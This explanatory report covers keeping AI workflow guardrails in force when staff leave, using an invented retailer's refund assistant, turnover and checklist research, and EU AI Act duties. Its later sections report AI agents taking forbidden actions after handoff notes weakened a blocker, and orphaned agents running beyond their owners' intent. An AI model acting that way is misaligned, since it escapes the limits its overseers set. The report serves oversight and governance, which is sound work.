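# Keeping AI workflow guardrails in force when staff change: workflow cards, runbooks and handover

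## What guardrails are and how they are lost when staff leave

Many organisations now have AI workflows, meaning recurring work in which an AI system does some of the steps and people do, check or approve the others. For example, an AI system may draft notes during a consultation for a doctor to correct, or an insurance analyst may decide the claims that a model could not settle. A guardrail is a constraint on what the workflow may do, what data it may use, or when a person must decide. Some guardrails are software, such as a filter that blocks certain replies, but many are only things that people know to do.

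The builder is the person who designed the workflow and knows why it works the way it does. The operator runs it day to day. The workflow owner is the named person who may change, pause or retire it. In a small team, one person often fills all three roles. When that person changes jobs, the successor inherits a working workflow and may learn to run it in an afternoon. Learning what it must never do can take much longer, and there may be nobody left to ask.

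In an invented example, an online retailer uses an AI system that reads a customer's message and the order record, then drafts a refund decision and a reply. A clerk checks the draft and approves refunds of up to €100. Larger refunds go to a supervisor. The clerks are the operators of this refund assistant. Its workflow owner, a customer service analyst who built it and wrote its instructions, is about to leave.

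### What guardrails limit

Guardrails are easier to find by asking whether something limits data, actions, amounts, who sees an output, or what can proceed without a human decision. Real workflows have guardrails of all these kinds. *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* (Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 AI systems in active use and how people oversee them. Over five months, the researchers sent more than 80 invitations, as well as messages to mailing lists, and interviewed people who develop, deploy or maintain an AI system in their own organisation. Interviews lasted about 45 minutes. Usually one researcher asked questions while another drew the workflow as a flowchart and corrected it on the spot, and the practitioner later approved a written summary. Twelve of the systems are in the public sector, and eight are in health.

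| What the guardrail limits | In the refund assistant | In a system from Fabric |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The AI reads the message and the order record, and no other customer's file | A tool that blurs people in street photographs does not keep the originals |
| Actions | The AI drafts; it cannot pay out money or send a reply | A local government chatbot gives a preset reply on sensitive topics |
| Amounts | A clerk may approve up to €100 | A lender sets the number of credit officers on an application by the size of the loan |
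| Audience | Staff remarks about a customer stay with staff | A quiz tool sends feedback that fails its safety checks to the teacher, not the student |
| Required human decisions | A person approves every decision | A doctor reviews the AI's referral letter before it goes out |

These kinds of guardrail overlap. The €100 limit caps an amount and also determines who must check it. An insurer in the repository lets its AI system deny a claim without an analyst only if the claim is simple and the system's confidence is above a set threshold. This rule both limits an action and determines when a human must decide. The categories are mainly useful as a set of questions to ask a builder.

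Some guardrails consist only of doing steps in a certain order. In the chest X-ray system documented in Fabric, the radiologist looks at the original image before opening the version on which the AI has marked suspicious regions. *Documenting Deployment with Fabric* explains that, with a similar system that reads CT scans, radiologists who do not look at the original first may come to rely on the AI's version. The finished report would not show which image the radiologist opened first.

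Fabric is limited as evidence because Jorgensen and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks, could not verify what practitioners told them, and draw no conclusion about whether the guardrails work. The repository is more informative about where guardrails come from. They range from those set by regulation to what the study calls ad-hoc practices, which a developer or user settles by personal judgement. Two of the 20 systems had nothing stricter than ad-hoc practices, including the quiz tool, whose developer chooses both the safety checks and the thresholds. Even though they still worked with the systems, most of the practitioners could not point to best-practice guidance on AI governance, and some realised only midway through the interview that their system contained more than one model. None of the interview questions in the study's appendix asks what would happen to a guardrail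 if the person who chose it left.

### Five ways a guardrail disappears

Guardrails are probably most often lost because nobody wrote them down. Each morning, the builder of the refund assistant skims the queue, takes out any message that mentions an injury and forwards it to the product safety team. She has never thought of this as a rule, so she hasn't recorded it. A month after she leaves, a customer writes that a faulty kettle has scalded his hand. The AI drafts an apology and a €35 refund. The clerk approves it because €35 is well under €100, and nobody tells the product safety team.

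For *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers who write flight software at a national space research centre, and held five more interviews at other organisations where failures are costly. Eight of the ten engineers said that documenting lessons from failures was informal and left to the individual, and half said that nobody documented the lessons. The study is small and concerns software faults, not AI workflows. But a guardrail is very often this kind of lesson, a lasting change that one person made to their own work after something went wrong.

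Instructions written for AI systems may have the same gap. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026), a preprint from Yahoo, cites a study of 2,303 agent context files, the standing instructions that a coding agent reads from a software project. Only 14.5% of the files specify governance and security constraints. Some of the other projects may not need such constraints, or may enforce them in software, so an omission doesn't necessarily mean that a rule is missing.

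A builder can also write down a rule but leave out the reason. The refund assistant's instructions contain the line "Opened headphones always go to the supervisor." The builder added it after several customers returned counterfeit pairs in genuine boxes, but she didn't record that. Her successor sees the supervisor spending an hour a day on €40 headphones and reasonably deletes the line. Waiting times drop, and for some weeks the change looks like an improvement. TechTarget's *Ways to protect data platforms from turnover risk*, a trade-press advice article rather than a study, lists the rationale for decisions among the things commonly lost when data staff leave. A manager who knew the radiologists' viewing order but not the reason for it could likewise reverse it in good faith to save time.

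Other rules exist only in a personal account or a private prompt. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) argues that the expertise of knowledge workers now accumulates in prompts, worked examples, stored memory and logs. The paper is concerned with workers who leave and lose access to all this while the employer keeps a working capability. When the prompt is in a private account, the employer can lose access instead. For example, the builder of a refund assistant might keep its instructions as a saved prompt in her own account with the AI provider, including a rule that the model must never repeat staff remarks such as "possible fraud, keep an eye on him" in a reply. The IT department closes the account on her last day, as it should, since otherwise the retailer may end up with an orphaned agent, an AI agent that keeps running after the person responsible for it has left or moved. The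 clerks then write a new prompt from memory, and it produces good drafts. But it lacks the rule about staff remarks, which nobody remembers because no such remarks appeared in replies while the rule was working.

A guardrail can also weaken when an experienced reviewer leaves. The clerk's approval is a guardrail, but how much it catches depends on the clerk. A clerk with nine years in the job notices when a third "parcel never arrived" claim in a month comes from the same building under a new surname, and she rings the courier. Her replacement sees three unrelated claims, each under €100 and each with a sensible draft attached. The approval step is still there, and an auditor would find it in working order. At the space research centre, the engineers all named their most senior colleague as the person to ask when something went wrong, and one complained that otherwise you had to hope to find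 somebody who remembered. This loss is harder to prevent than a missing sentence in a prompt, because much of what the clerk uses is tacit knowledge, know-how that she has not put into words and perhaps could not.

Sometimes nobody writes a rule because something in the surroundings already prevents the problem. The retailer's old payment system, for example, refused a second refund on the same order. The builder knew this, so she never told the AI or the clerks to check for earlier refunds. After she leaves, the finance department replaces the payment system with one that allows any number of refunds per order. A clerk approves €80 on an order and another €80 a week later, so the customer receives €160 without a supervisor seeing the case. The builder would have raised this before the switch, but nobody else knew that the workflow relied on the old system's limit.

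Bought-in AI systems make such dependence more likely. Many of the organisations in Fabric use another company's system and have less control over its inner workings. The only guardrail Fabric records for its writing assistant is the supplier's content filter, on the least restrictive setting. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) advises organisations to revisit their division of expertise when members leave or assumptions change. This is sound advice, but it depends on someone having listed the assumptions.

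### Why the output gives no warning

Older office procedures often fail visibly. A form comes back with an empty box, or a new employee's letter is so clumsy that a colleague steps in. When the refund assistant is missing a constraint, no error appears. The model still writes a plausible reply from whatever instructions and records it receives, such as the kind, well-phrased letter to the customer with the scalded hand.

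AI assistance also makes it harder to see who is new. Chief Talent Officer's *Humans in the lead* (2026) reports on research by Stanford and MIT economists who studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents. With AI assistance, the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and those with two months in the job performed as well as unassisted colleagues with more than six. A beginner's shaky answers used to prompt somebody to sit down with them, and unwritten rules tend to come up in such conversations. The study as reported covers the agents' performance but not whether they followed rules nobody had told them, so the concern that assisted beginners may miss these rules is an inference from the study rather than one of its findings.

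A new human colleague might draw on habits from earlier jobs and ask whether injury complaints really belong in the ordinary queue. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, argues that AI agents lack this background. Their behaviour rests on prompts, memory, tools, permissions and validators (software checks on what they produce), while a person's rests partly on professional identity and a sense of responsibility. This probably understates what a current model will do unasked, since it may well flag an injury or an obvious fraud. But it can only flag what people in general recognise as a problem, and no model has learnt from public text that this retailer once had trouble with counterfeit headphones. Bakal makes a similar point about software companies, where AI agents and newly hired engineers both have to guess at conventions that exist only as "tribal knowledge".

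The difficulty grows when one AI agent passes work to another. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests this with synthetic office tasks. A reviewer with access to the full policy identifies a blocker, such as a missing approval. A model then writes a handoff note, and a separate executor, which sees the note but not the policy record, chooses an action. Under the study's baseline rules, the executor must fall back on a permitted alternative if the note includes the blocker or a duty to check for approval. A caveat alone does not stop the executor. If the model rewrites "do not share this before the owner approves" as "approval may still be pending", the guardrail is lost, even though the note appears to mention it. Liu identifies a related weakness, which is that agents treat compressed summaries as authoritative. A clerk who takes over the refund assistant with one page of notes from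 a predecessor is in much the same position as the executor.

### Losing the rule, its reason or the authority to apply it

When colleagues complain that "the knowledge left with her", they may mean different problems that need different remedies. For example, if a new clerk approves €140 because he has never heard of the €100 limit, one written sentence would have prevented the mistake.

Another clerk knows the limit but not what it is for. When a customer asks for €90 back and a €30 voucher for the trouble, the clerk can't tell whether the voucher counts towards the limit. It counts if the limit is meant to stop any single employee from giving away more than €100 of the retailer's money, but not if the limit exists because large card refunds need an extra check by finance. The clerk has to guess, and with a long queue he will probably choose the answer that clears it faster.

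A third clerk knows the rule and the reason for it and still cannot keep to it. In December the head of sales asks the team to approve everything up to €250 without checks until the holidays are over. The builder would have refused, as she was entitled to do as workflow owner. The clerk took over her tasks but not her role as owner, and nobody has told him whether he may refuse, or who may. Something similar had happened at the space research centre. The senior engineer described questionnaires intended to bring lessons from past failures into new designs, but no other interviewee had mentioned them. When Anandayuvaraj and colleagues pointed this out, he conceded that people did not use them and that it was impossible to make everyone do so. At least one person understood the purpose of the questionnaires, but nobody was in a position to insist on their use. A workflow card, the short document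 that states a workflow's guardrails and owners, therefore has to name who may change a rule as well as state the rule itself.

Even careful records can leave it unclear whether a team may change a guardrail. In their main text, Jorgensen and colleagues present the insurer's confidence threshold as an example of best practice, which a team can decide for itself. But their appendix lists the choice of the same threshold as organisation policy, which staff have to follow. An analyst who wanted to lower the threshold would need to know which applies.

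## What studies show about turnover and written procedures

Researchers have measured how turnover, the rate at which staff leave and are replaced, affects an organisation's results, and some have asked whether prescribed procedures reduce the harm. Their evidence comes from shops, public offices and hospitals, so it applies to the refund assistant only by analogy. On the whole, it suggests that procedures help when people leave, provided somebody makes sure that staff follow them.

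### Turnover in shops

Ton and Huckman (2008), in *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, come closest to the retailer's situation. They used 48 months of turnover data from the US stores of a large retail chain and found that higher turnover was associated with lower profit margins and poorer customer service. Rising turnover did not hurt performance in stores where managers insisted on the prescribed way of doing each task, but it clearly hurt performance where managers let people deviate from it.

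The stores belonged to one chain, so they presumably had much the same manuals. If so, the difference between the strict and lax stores was whether anyone made staff follow the manual. The retailer would then gain little from a list of guardrails that supervisors let clerks ignore in a busy week.

LSE's *Companies face special challenges when employee departures pick up speed* covers 988 stores of a large US chain, each with about 100 employees. An 18% rise in a store's turnover rate (one standard deviation, or roughly a typical-sized change in those data) was associated with an 8.9% fall in quarterly profit, or about $170,000. This was in addition to any effect of the store's usual level of turnover.

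The link is much weaker across many kinds of firm. Hancock, Allen and colleagues (2013) pooled earlier studies in *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* and found a correlation of −0.10 between turnover and customer service, and of −0.12 between turnover and measures of quality and safety. The latter means that differences in turnover account for between 1% and 2% of the differences in quality and safety. This link is small, but it was among the stronger ones they found, and quality and safety are probably the closest outcomes in this literature to keeping a guardrail in force.

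None of these figures proves that departures cause bad results, since people also leave shops that are already doing badly. Kuhn and Yu (2019), in *How Costly is Turnover?*, point out that yearly data make it hard to tell whether sales fell because people left or people left because sales were falling. They say Ton and Huckman's monthly data reduce this problem. But monthly data can't show whether strictness itself protected the stores, because nobody assigned strict and lax managers to stores at random. A manager who keeps people to the procedures may also train newcomers better, or notice sooner that a replacement is struggling.

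Turnover may even cause stores to follow procedures less closely. Ton also studied a retailer with more than 260 stores and found, according to strategy+business, that employees followed processes such as restocking less well when a store had too few people. A store that loses four people in a month may drop its procedures because nobody has time for them, and telling its manager to be stricter would then do little. The procedures still plausibly gave stores some protection from the effects of turnover, because a newcomer who can look up how to do a task depends less on whoever did it before, but how much protection they gave is an open question.

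Kuhn and Yu avoided the reverse-causation problem in their study of 118 menswear stores, which one Chinese company runs with teams of two to seven. Employees had to give two weeks' notice, so a fall in sales during those weeks could not have caused their decision to leave. In total, ten percent more turnover cost the company only about as much as a 0.6% pay rise. One reason is that the company used the notice period to hire, and only a quarter of departures left a team short of people.

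Kuhn and Yu found that 63% of the output lost around a departure was lost before the person left. They attribute this partly to the time colleagues spend on recruiting and partly to reduced effort once the departure date is set. Many employers would ask for handover notes in those same two weeks before the departure. Sales also dipped after a replacement joined, even when the replacement already knew the company and the trade. Kuhn and Yu attribute this dip to the team having to learn to work with a new person, which a written procedure would not have prevented.

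### When some turnover helps

In *Linking turnover to organizational performance*, Wynen, Van Dooren and colleagues (2019) also examined how turnover relates to performance in prescribed work, using data from 30 divisions of one agency. For tasks with many standards and rules, they found that performance improved as turnover rose from a low level, then peaked and declined as turnover rose further.

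Researchers usually test for such a curve by fitting an equation of this form, along with other factors that might affect performance:

performance = a₁ × turnover + a₂ × turnover²

If a₁ is positive and a₂ is negative, the first term dominates at low turnover and the second at high turnover, so the curve rises and then falls, peaking where turnover equals −a₁/(2a₂). *Performance Costs and Benefits of Collective Turnover* (Zubanov and Shakina, 2023) cites a survey in which only 35 of 156 studies had found a curved relation, and most studies that find a curve find an inverted U.

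They also explain how one can arise. Suppose half of a retailer's 100 refund clerks are badly suited to the job. Badly suited clerks are more likely to leave, so perhaps 14 of the first 20 to leave are badly suited. The 20 replacements come from the same labour market, so about 10 of them will be badly suited too. The team now has 46 badly suited clerks instead of 50 and works a little better. If all 100 leave, the new team will again have about 50 badly suited clerks, and the retailer will have paid for 100 departures without improving the team.

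The argument holds only if the badly suited clerks are less productive as well as more likely to leave, and if each departure causes little disruption. Otherwise performance falls from the start. Heavily prescribed work may well meet the second condition, since a newcomer can follow the rules from the first week.

Wynen and colleagues' result conflicts with Ton and Huckman's less than it appears to. If performance rises and then falls as turnover increases, a straight line fitted to the data can come out flat, so stores on both sides of the peak could show no harm from turnover on average. The two teams also define "process conformance" differently. Ton and Huckman mean how firmly a manager enforces the procedures, while Wynen and colleagues mean the extent to which standards and rules for the task exist. Their real disagreement is about high turnover, such as a retailer losing three of its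 five refund clerks in one spring. In Wynen and colleagues' results, rules stop protecting a division once enough people leave, whereas Ton and Huckman report no such limit for the strict stores.

Zubanov and Shakina applied their model to two retail firms. In the first, they saw signs of an inverted U, with sales rising and then falling as turnover increased, and the net cost of turnover was about zero. In the second, sales only fell as turnover rose, at a net cost of about 1% of sales. Their interviews with top managers suggested that the results differed because the second firm relied more on what its workers knew, paid them better and trained them more thoroughly, so it had fewer badly suited people to lose and lost more with each departure. In both firms, sales fell after a manager left. The builder of the refund assistant is more like those managers, and the second firm's knowledgeable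 staff, than like a salesperson whom the first firm can easily replace.

Sales figures can also be misleading about who is worth keeping. A clerk who calls the courier about a third missing parcel processes fewer claims an hour than a colleague who approves every claim. Judged by output, she may seem badly suited to the job, and her departure would look like an improvement.

### Surgical checklists

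Surgeons have tested something much more like a workflow card. In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) studied the introduction of a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Toronto to Ifakara in Tanzania. They designed the list to improve communication within the surgical team and make care more consistent. Deaths fell by 47% and complications by 36%, according to the article *Surgical checklists*, which also cites a 62% fall in deaths in a study of emergency surgery. Four countries had already set up national programmes to bring the checklist into every operating room, according to Harvard's *surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009).

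Later results were less uniform. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies and reaches the conclusion in its title. In a British study of 965 orthopaedic procedures, deaths went from 1.9% to 1.6% and complications from 8.5% to 7.6%, changes small enough to be due to chance. In an American study with a sample of 6,935, deaths went from 0.9% to 1%. Infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% in that study, but six other types of surgery showed no clear change. The colorectal result may also be due to chance, because with seven independent comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, a checklist that did nothing would still have about a 30% chance of appearing to work in at least one of them.

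A lack of training doesn't explain the two disappointing results, at least not in any simple way. The British staff had a training video and group teaching, and the American programme included team training, monitoring and coaching.

The small number of deaths may be part of the explanation. In the British study, the fall from 1.9% to 1.6% amounts to about three deaths at most, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. The studies also differ in size. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* covers 13 of them, with samples ranging from 294 patients in Iran to more than 200,000 in Canada. All 13 used convenience samples, meaning they included patients who were easy to include instead of choosing them at random. Five compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the checklist. With that design, a researcher may credit the checklist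 with an improvement that came from a new surgeon or a better antibiotic.

A hospital's existing practice probably matters too, because a checklist item helps a patient only if the team would otherwise have missed that step. Atul Gawande, senior author of the 2009 study, took its results as a sign that gaps in teamwork and safety practice were substantial in rich and poor countries alike. A hospital that has already closed those gaps has less to gain from the same 19-item checklist.

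*Surgical checklists* notes that in some cases the practical use of the list fell short. A team can tick every item while half the room is doing something else, and the completed form will look the same as one from a team that paid attention. The retailer could soon have the same problem. If each refund draft came with the question "Does the customer mention an injury?", a clerk on his two-hundredth draft of the week might well tick "no" before reading the message. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* similarly distinguishes between delivering records at a handover and establishing that the recipient understands them, though this is a design argument without experimental evidence.

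The analogy with surgery is weakest on whether staff already know the reasons for the rules. A nurse who joins a new hospital knows from her training why somebody counts the sponges, but a new refund clerk has had no similar training to explain why opened headphones go to the supervisor. A bare list may therefore work better in an operating theatre than in the retailer's office, even if staff in both places use it conscientiously.

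### Whether AI assistance passes on the reasons

In the Stanford and MIT study of customer-support workers, novices and less skilled workers gained the most from an AI assistant. As *Expertise capture in workplace AI* explains, the assistant was trained on successful workers' conversations and spread ways of talking to customers that those workers had never spelled out. This is good evidence that tacit knowledge can pass from experienced people to beginners without anybody writing a manual.

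It is much less clear that the reasons for limits are passed on in the same way. Conversations show what a skilled worker said to a customer, but they seldom show what she decided against, and they cannot show a case she removed before any conversation began. The builder of the refund assistant took injury complaints out of the queue, so her team's replies would include no examples of them, and a model trained on those replies would not learn to treat the complaint about the scalded hand differently from one about a late parcel.

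*Expertise capture in workplace AI* gives an example of the same difficulty. A support worker replaces an unsuitable AI answer with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The system stores both answers and records who contributed the correction. A quality team then turns the correction into a model example, which may later help to train a successor. As described, the system doesn't record the reason for the exception. An assistant that learnt from such examples might offer the exception to anyone who pleads hardship, without the required approval.

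The best argument for relying on logs instead of written procedures is that logs can hold more than anyone has written down. Repeated decisions to accept or reject a draft reveal a worker's judgement even if she never explains it. If supervisors refused enough refunds on opened headphones, a model trained on those decisions could learn to avoid approving them. But it would not learn that counterfeits were the reason, so it could not detect when the pattern had stopped being useful, for instance after the retailer began to check serial numbers. Training also stores the pattern in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, where nobody can read it as a rule and removing it cleanly is very difficult. To check whether the headphone rule still applies, a workflow owner needs it written down where she can find and change it.

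Workers may also withhold what they know if they expect an employer to use it against them, as in research that *Expertise capture in workplace AI* points to. Beginners may meanwhile get less practice. Participants in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) described AI tools taking over tasks that used to go to junior colleagues, and worried about how those colleagues would learn. Their concern is not a measured effect, but a clerk who has only ever approved good drafts has had little chance to learn what a bad one looks like.

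### What nobody has measured

At least among research preprints, no study seems to have followed an AI workflow through a staff change and checked whether its guardrails stayed in force. Ton and Huckman measured profit margin and customer service, the surgical researchers counted deaths and complications, and the customer-support study measured speed. A refund team could do well on profit, service and speed for months while paying refunds on counterfeit headphones. Research on handover between people, such as the I-PASS study in hospitals, concerns patients rather than AI workflows.

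Employers mostly don't collect the missing information either. According to *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026), most organisations track AI's impact through usage logs, investment, productivity and headcount. The paper proposes that they record, for each workflow, what an AI agent may generate, recommend, decide or execute. Comparing these records from before and after a departure would at least show whether the permissions had changed. *Developing an AI Assistant for Knowledge Management and Workforce Training* (2026) finds little empirical research on putting AI knowledge systems to work in US state transport departments, where long-serving staff may take decades of experience with them when they retire.

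*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, the closest study to a direct test, examines handoff notes between AI agents rather than people. Its main experiment ran 1,296 trials with six model configurations, and the reviewing model correctly identified the blocker in every trial. When the note passed the blocker on intact, the executor never took a forbidden action. When the note left the problem to another owner, the blocker was no longer stated as binding in 77% of the notes, and the executor took a forbidden action in 61% of trials. Repeated summarising weakened the blocker in 97% of the notes but led to a forbidden action in only 32% of trials. Counting only forbidden actions would therefore have made repeated summarising look safer, although it damaged more of the notes.

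In a further comparison, the researchers ran 64 notes, most of them damaged, through two executors each. With the notes unchanged, the executors took a forbidden action 85% of the time. Restoring four details reduced this to zero. These were that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do meanwhile. Telling the executors to check for authorisation instead reduced the rate to 1.6%, but left the notes damaged. Anyone who looked only at the executors' actions would have concluded that the handoff was sound, but the next executor without that instruction would have received the same bad notes.

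It is unclear how much of this applies to people. The experiment's basic rules required the executor to treat the note as authoritative, whereas a clerk can distrust a vague note and phone the person who wrote it. But after the builder has left, the clerk may have nobody to call, and a busy clerk with a plausible draft may see no reason to try.

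## Deciding which workflows to document first

A clerk with only a vague note and nobody to phone would be better off if someone had questioned the workflow's builder before she left. But questioning a builder and writing up the answers takes hours, and a retailer with thirty AI workflows won't document them all before the next resignation. It has to choose which to document first, and it can only choose from the workflows it knows about.

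### Making the inventory

An inventory needs one entry per workflow, short enough that a busy person will fill it in. The retailer's entry for the refund assistant might look like this.

| What to list | Refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Drafts refund decisions and replies to customers |
| Owner and deputy | The customer service analyst who built it; deputy: nobody |
| Operators | Five refund clerks, and a supervisor for refunds above €100 |
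| Data | The customer's message and the order record, including staff remarks |
| Powers | Reads orders and writes drafts; cannot pay out money or send a reply |
| Credentials | The analyst's own account with the AI provider; a read-only key to the order system |
| If the owner leaves tomorrow | IT closes her account, the instructions disappear with it, and the clerks write new ones from memory |

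The retailer should list under "powers" everything the software permits the workflow to do, even if nobody uses it. For example, if the workflow's key to the order system can also issue refunds, the workflow can pay out money. Under "credentials", the retailer should name the account and whoever administers it, but never the password. Moving accounts and keys to a successor is part of the handover. If a workflow has no deputy, writing "nobody" is better than leaving a gap, because a gap looks like something a colleague will fill in later.

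The last row is the most useful and usually takes the most thought. Some workflows stop when the owner leaves, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. Others keep running, and a colleague has the access and knowledge to change them. The worrying ones keep running when nobody can change them or even knows they are running.

Suppose a buyer at the retailer sets up an agent that reads the returns data every Monday and emails a claim to any supplier with more than 5% of a batch sent back. It runs on the company's automation platform under a shared account. When she moves to another department, IT has no reason to close the shared account, so the claims keep going out. The retailer later agrees a threshold of 8% with one supplier, but the orphaned agent still sends claims at 5%, and the supplier's puzzled replies go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

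The refund assistant has the opposite problem, since its instructions would be lost with the builder's personal account. A shared account prevents this loss but makes orphaned workflows more likely. The retailer therefore needs shared accounts, with an owner named for each in the inventory.

### Finding the workflows nobody listed

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. The alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that, in the previous year, 82% had discovered AI agents they had not known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. The alliance's page for the full report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), adds that 59% clearly document what their agents are for, but only 19% are highly confident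 that they fully retire them.

Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. It sells software that finds and controls AI agents, so alarming answers are good for its business. The press release's title also overstates the result, because an agent that a company has discovered is no longer unknown to it. The release contrasts the 82% with the 68% of respondents who were confident they could see their agents. The two answers don't have to conflict, although at least half of respondents must have given both, since 68 and 82 add up to 150. A company that searches properly will find agents it had missed, and may reasonably feel more confident afterwards. The 21% is harder to dismiss, because security staff have little reason to understate their own procedures.

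The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), which draws on a different survey, reports that only 15% of respondents said 76–100% of their agents had a defined owner. Another 34% said this of 26–50% of their agents, so the result does not mean that only 15% of agents have owners. The alliance ran the survey in September and November 2025 and received 445 responses. Zenity, another seller of agent security, financed it.

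Neither set of published results includes a count of orphaned agents. The retailer's records might still list the buyer as the owner of her returns agent long after she stopped looking at it, so the agent would count as both known and owned. Even if an inventory is complete when it is made, agents can become orphaned later if nobody checks the names when people move.

The January survey is more helpful on where to look. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plug-ins (47%). Developer-made workflows and software subscriptions with built-in automation followed, at 40% each. The retailer could therefore start with its scheduled jobs, the list of keys to its order system, and the automation settings in its helpdesk software. Expense claims for AI subscriptions may reveal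 a few more agents.

None of these searches will find a recruiter who pastes each morning's applications into a chatbot and asks for the best ten. This AI workflow may be the most harmful one in the company, but it involves no agent and leaves little for IT to find, so the retailer has to ask staff. "What would take you much longer if the AI tools were down for a week?" is likely to get better answers than "Do you use any unapproved AI?", particularly if managers promise not to punish anyone for admitting unapproved use.

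Inventories also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends keeping a trusted register of agents. Organisations should periodically compare it with the agents actually running and deny access to any that are not on it. This gives builders a strong reason to register their agents, though strict enforcement could shut down a useful one at a busy time. The register also doesn't address the recruiter's use of her chatbot.

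The same agencies suggest that organisations consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes before giving them to an agent. The retailer can apply this to its existing workflows. For example, if nobody knows who reads a weekly report, switching it off is quicker than documenting it.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to retailers in the EU, and to retailers outside it if people use their AI system's output there. A retailer's duties depend partly on whether it is a provider or a deployer. In the text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for something other than personal activity. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act uses "operator" for both kinds of company, not for a clerk who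 runs a workflow.

A company can become a provider without selling anything, because the Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". The retailer is normally a deployer if its HR department buys a finished screening product, but it may well be a provider if an HR analyst builds a screening system on top of a general AI model. Providers have considerably heavier duties, so the inventory should record who built each system as well as who uses it.

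AI literacy is the only duty here that applies to all three of the retailer's workflows, because Article 4 covers providers and deployers of any AI system. Until this summer, they had to ensure, as far as they could, that the people operating and using their systems had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, weakened this duty. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Companies must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still take account of people's training and experience and the context in which they use the system.

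A new refund clerk is one of these people. The duty does not require the retailer to write a workflow card, and a general course on AI might meet it. But a card is a sensible way to cover the context, since a general course would not cover cases such as counterfeit headphones. Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

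The Act's stricter duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, includes recruitment, specifically filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The Act exempts narrow preparatory tasks, but not systems that profile people, and a tool that ranks applicants normally does. The retailer's applicant screening is therefore very probably high-risk. The refund assistant and the meeting summaries, as described, are not high-risk.

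For high-risk systems, three articles of the Act as adopted in 2024 matter most when staff change:

- Article 13 obliges the provider to supply instructions for use. These have to cover the system's purpose, its known limits and the arrangements for human oversight.
- Article 14 obliges the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it.
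- Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow those instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer also has to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 26 requires overseers to have authority, but the clerk who knew the €100 limit and the reason for it did not know whether he could refuse the head of sales. If he were overseeing applicant screening, that would be a legal problem for the employer. The company still has this duty when the overseer leaves. If the only recruiter who understood the screening tool resigns, the retailer must have another competent person in place or stop using the tool.

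These high-risk duties, set out in Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, do not apply yet because the Omnibus delayed Sections 1 to 3, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. For the uses listed in Annex III, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For high-risk systems embedded in products, it is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body. The Omnibus also simplified documentation duties for small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so a smaller retailer should check the consolidated text before deciding how much to write.

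Under a transitional rule in the 2024 text, the high-risk duties apply to most systems already in service before the start date only once their design changes significantly. A retailer that wants to rely on this rule needs to know what its screening system looked like on that date and what has changed since. If the only person who knows has left, the retailer will struggle to show that the rule applies.

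Some legal limits already apply to tools that look harmless. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Suppose nobody thought the meeting-summary workflow was worth documenting, and the tool's supplier adds an option that reads participants' moods from their faces and voices. A new owner who turns the option on to see what it does could put the retailer in breach of the law.

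The Act also leaves data protection, consumer protection and product safety law in place. A refund request from a customer whose kettle scalded his hand is a product safety matter, even though the AI Act has little to do with refunds. When the retailer records its legal duties for each workflow, it should therefore check which other laws apply as well as how the AI Act classifies the system.

### Standards and guidance that companies choose to follow

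Nobody has to follow the documents in this part by default, although a customer can make one binding by writing it into a contract.

ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, is the closest of them to the problem of departing staff, though it does not mention AI. Its 2015 edition has a clause on organisational knowledge. A company that follows it has to work out what knowledge it needs to run its processes, maintain that knowledge and make it available to the extent necessary. When needs change, the company has to consider how to acquire the knowledge it lacks. An annex gives the loss of knowledge through staff turnover as one reason for the clause. A workflow card is one way to satisfy the clause, but the standard leaves the form open, so an auditor could accept a folder of notes that staff have never read.

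ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out a management system for AI. It requires a company to assign roles and responsibilities, assess risks, consider how its AI systems may affect individuals and society, and keep documents showing that it does so. Companies can be certified against it, but certification covers how a company manages AI in general, so it does not by itself show that applicant screening complies with Article 26.

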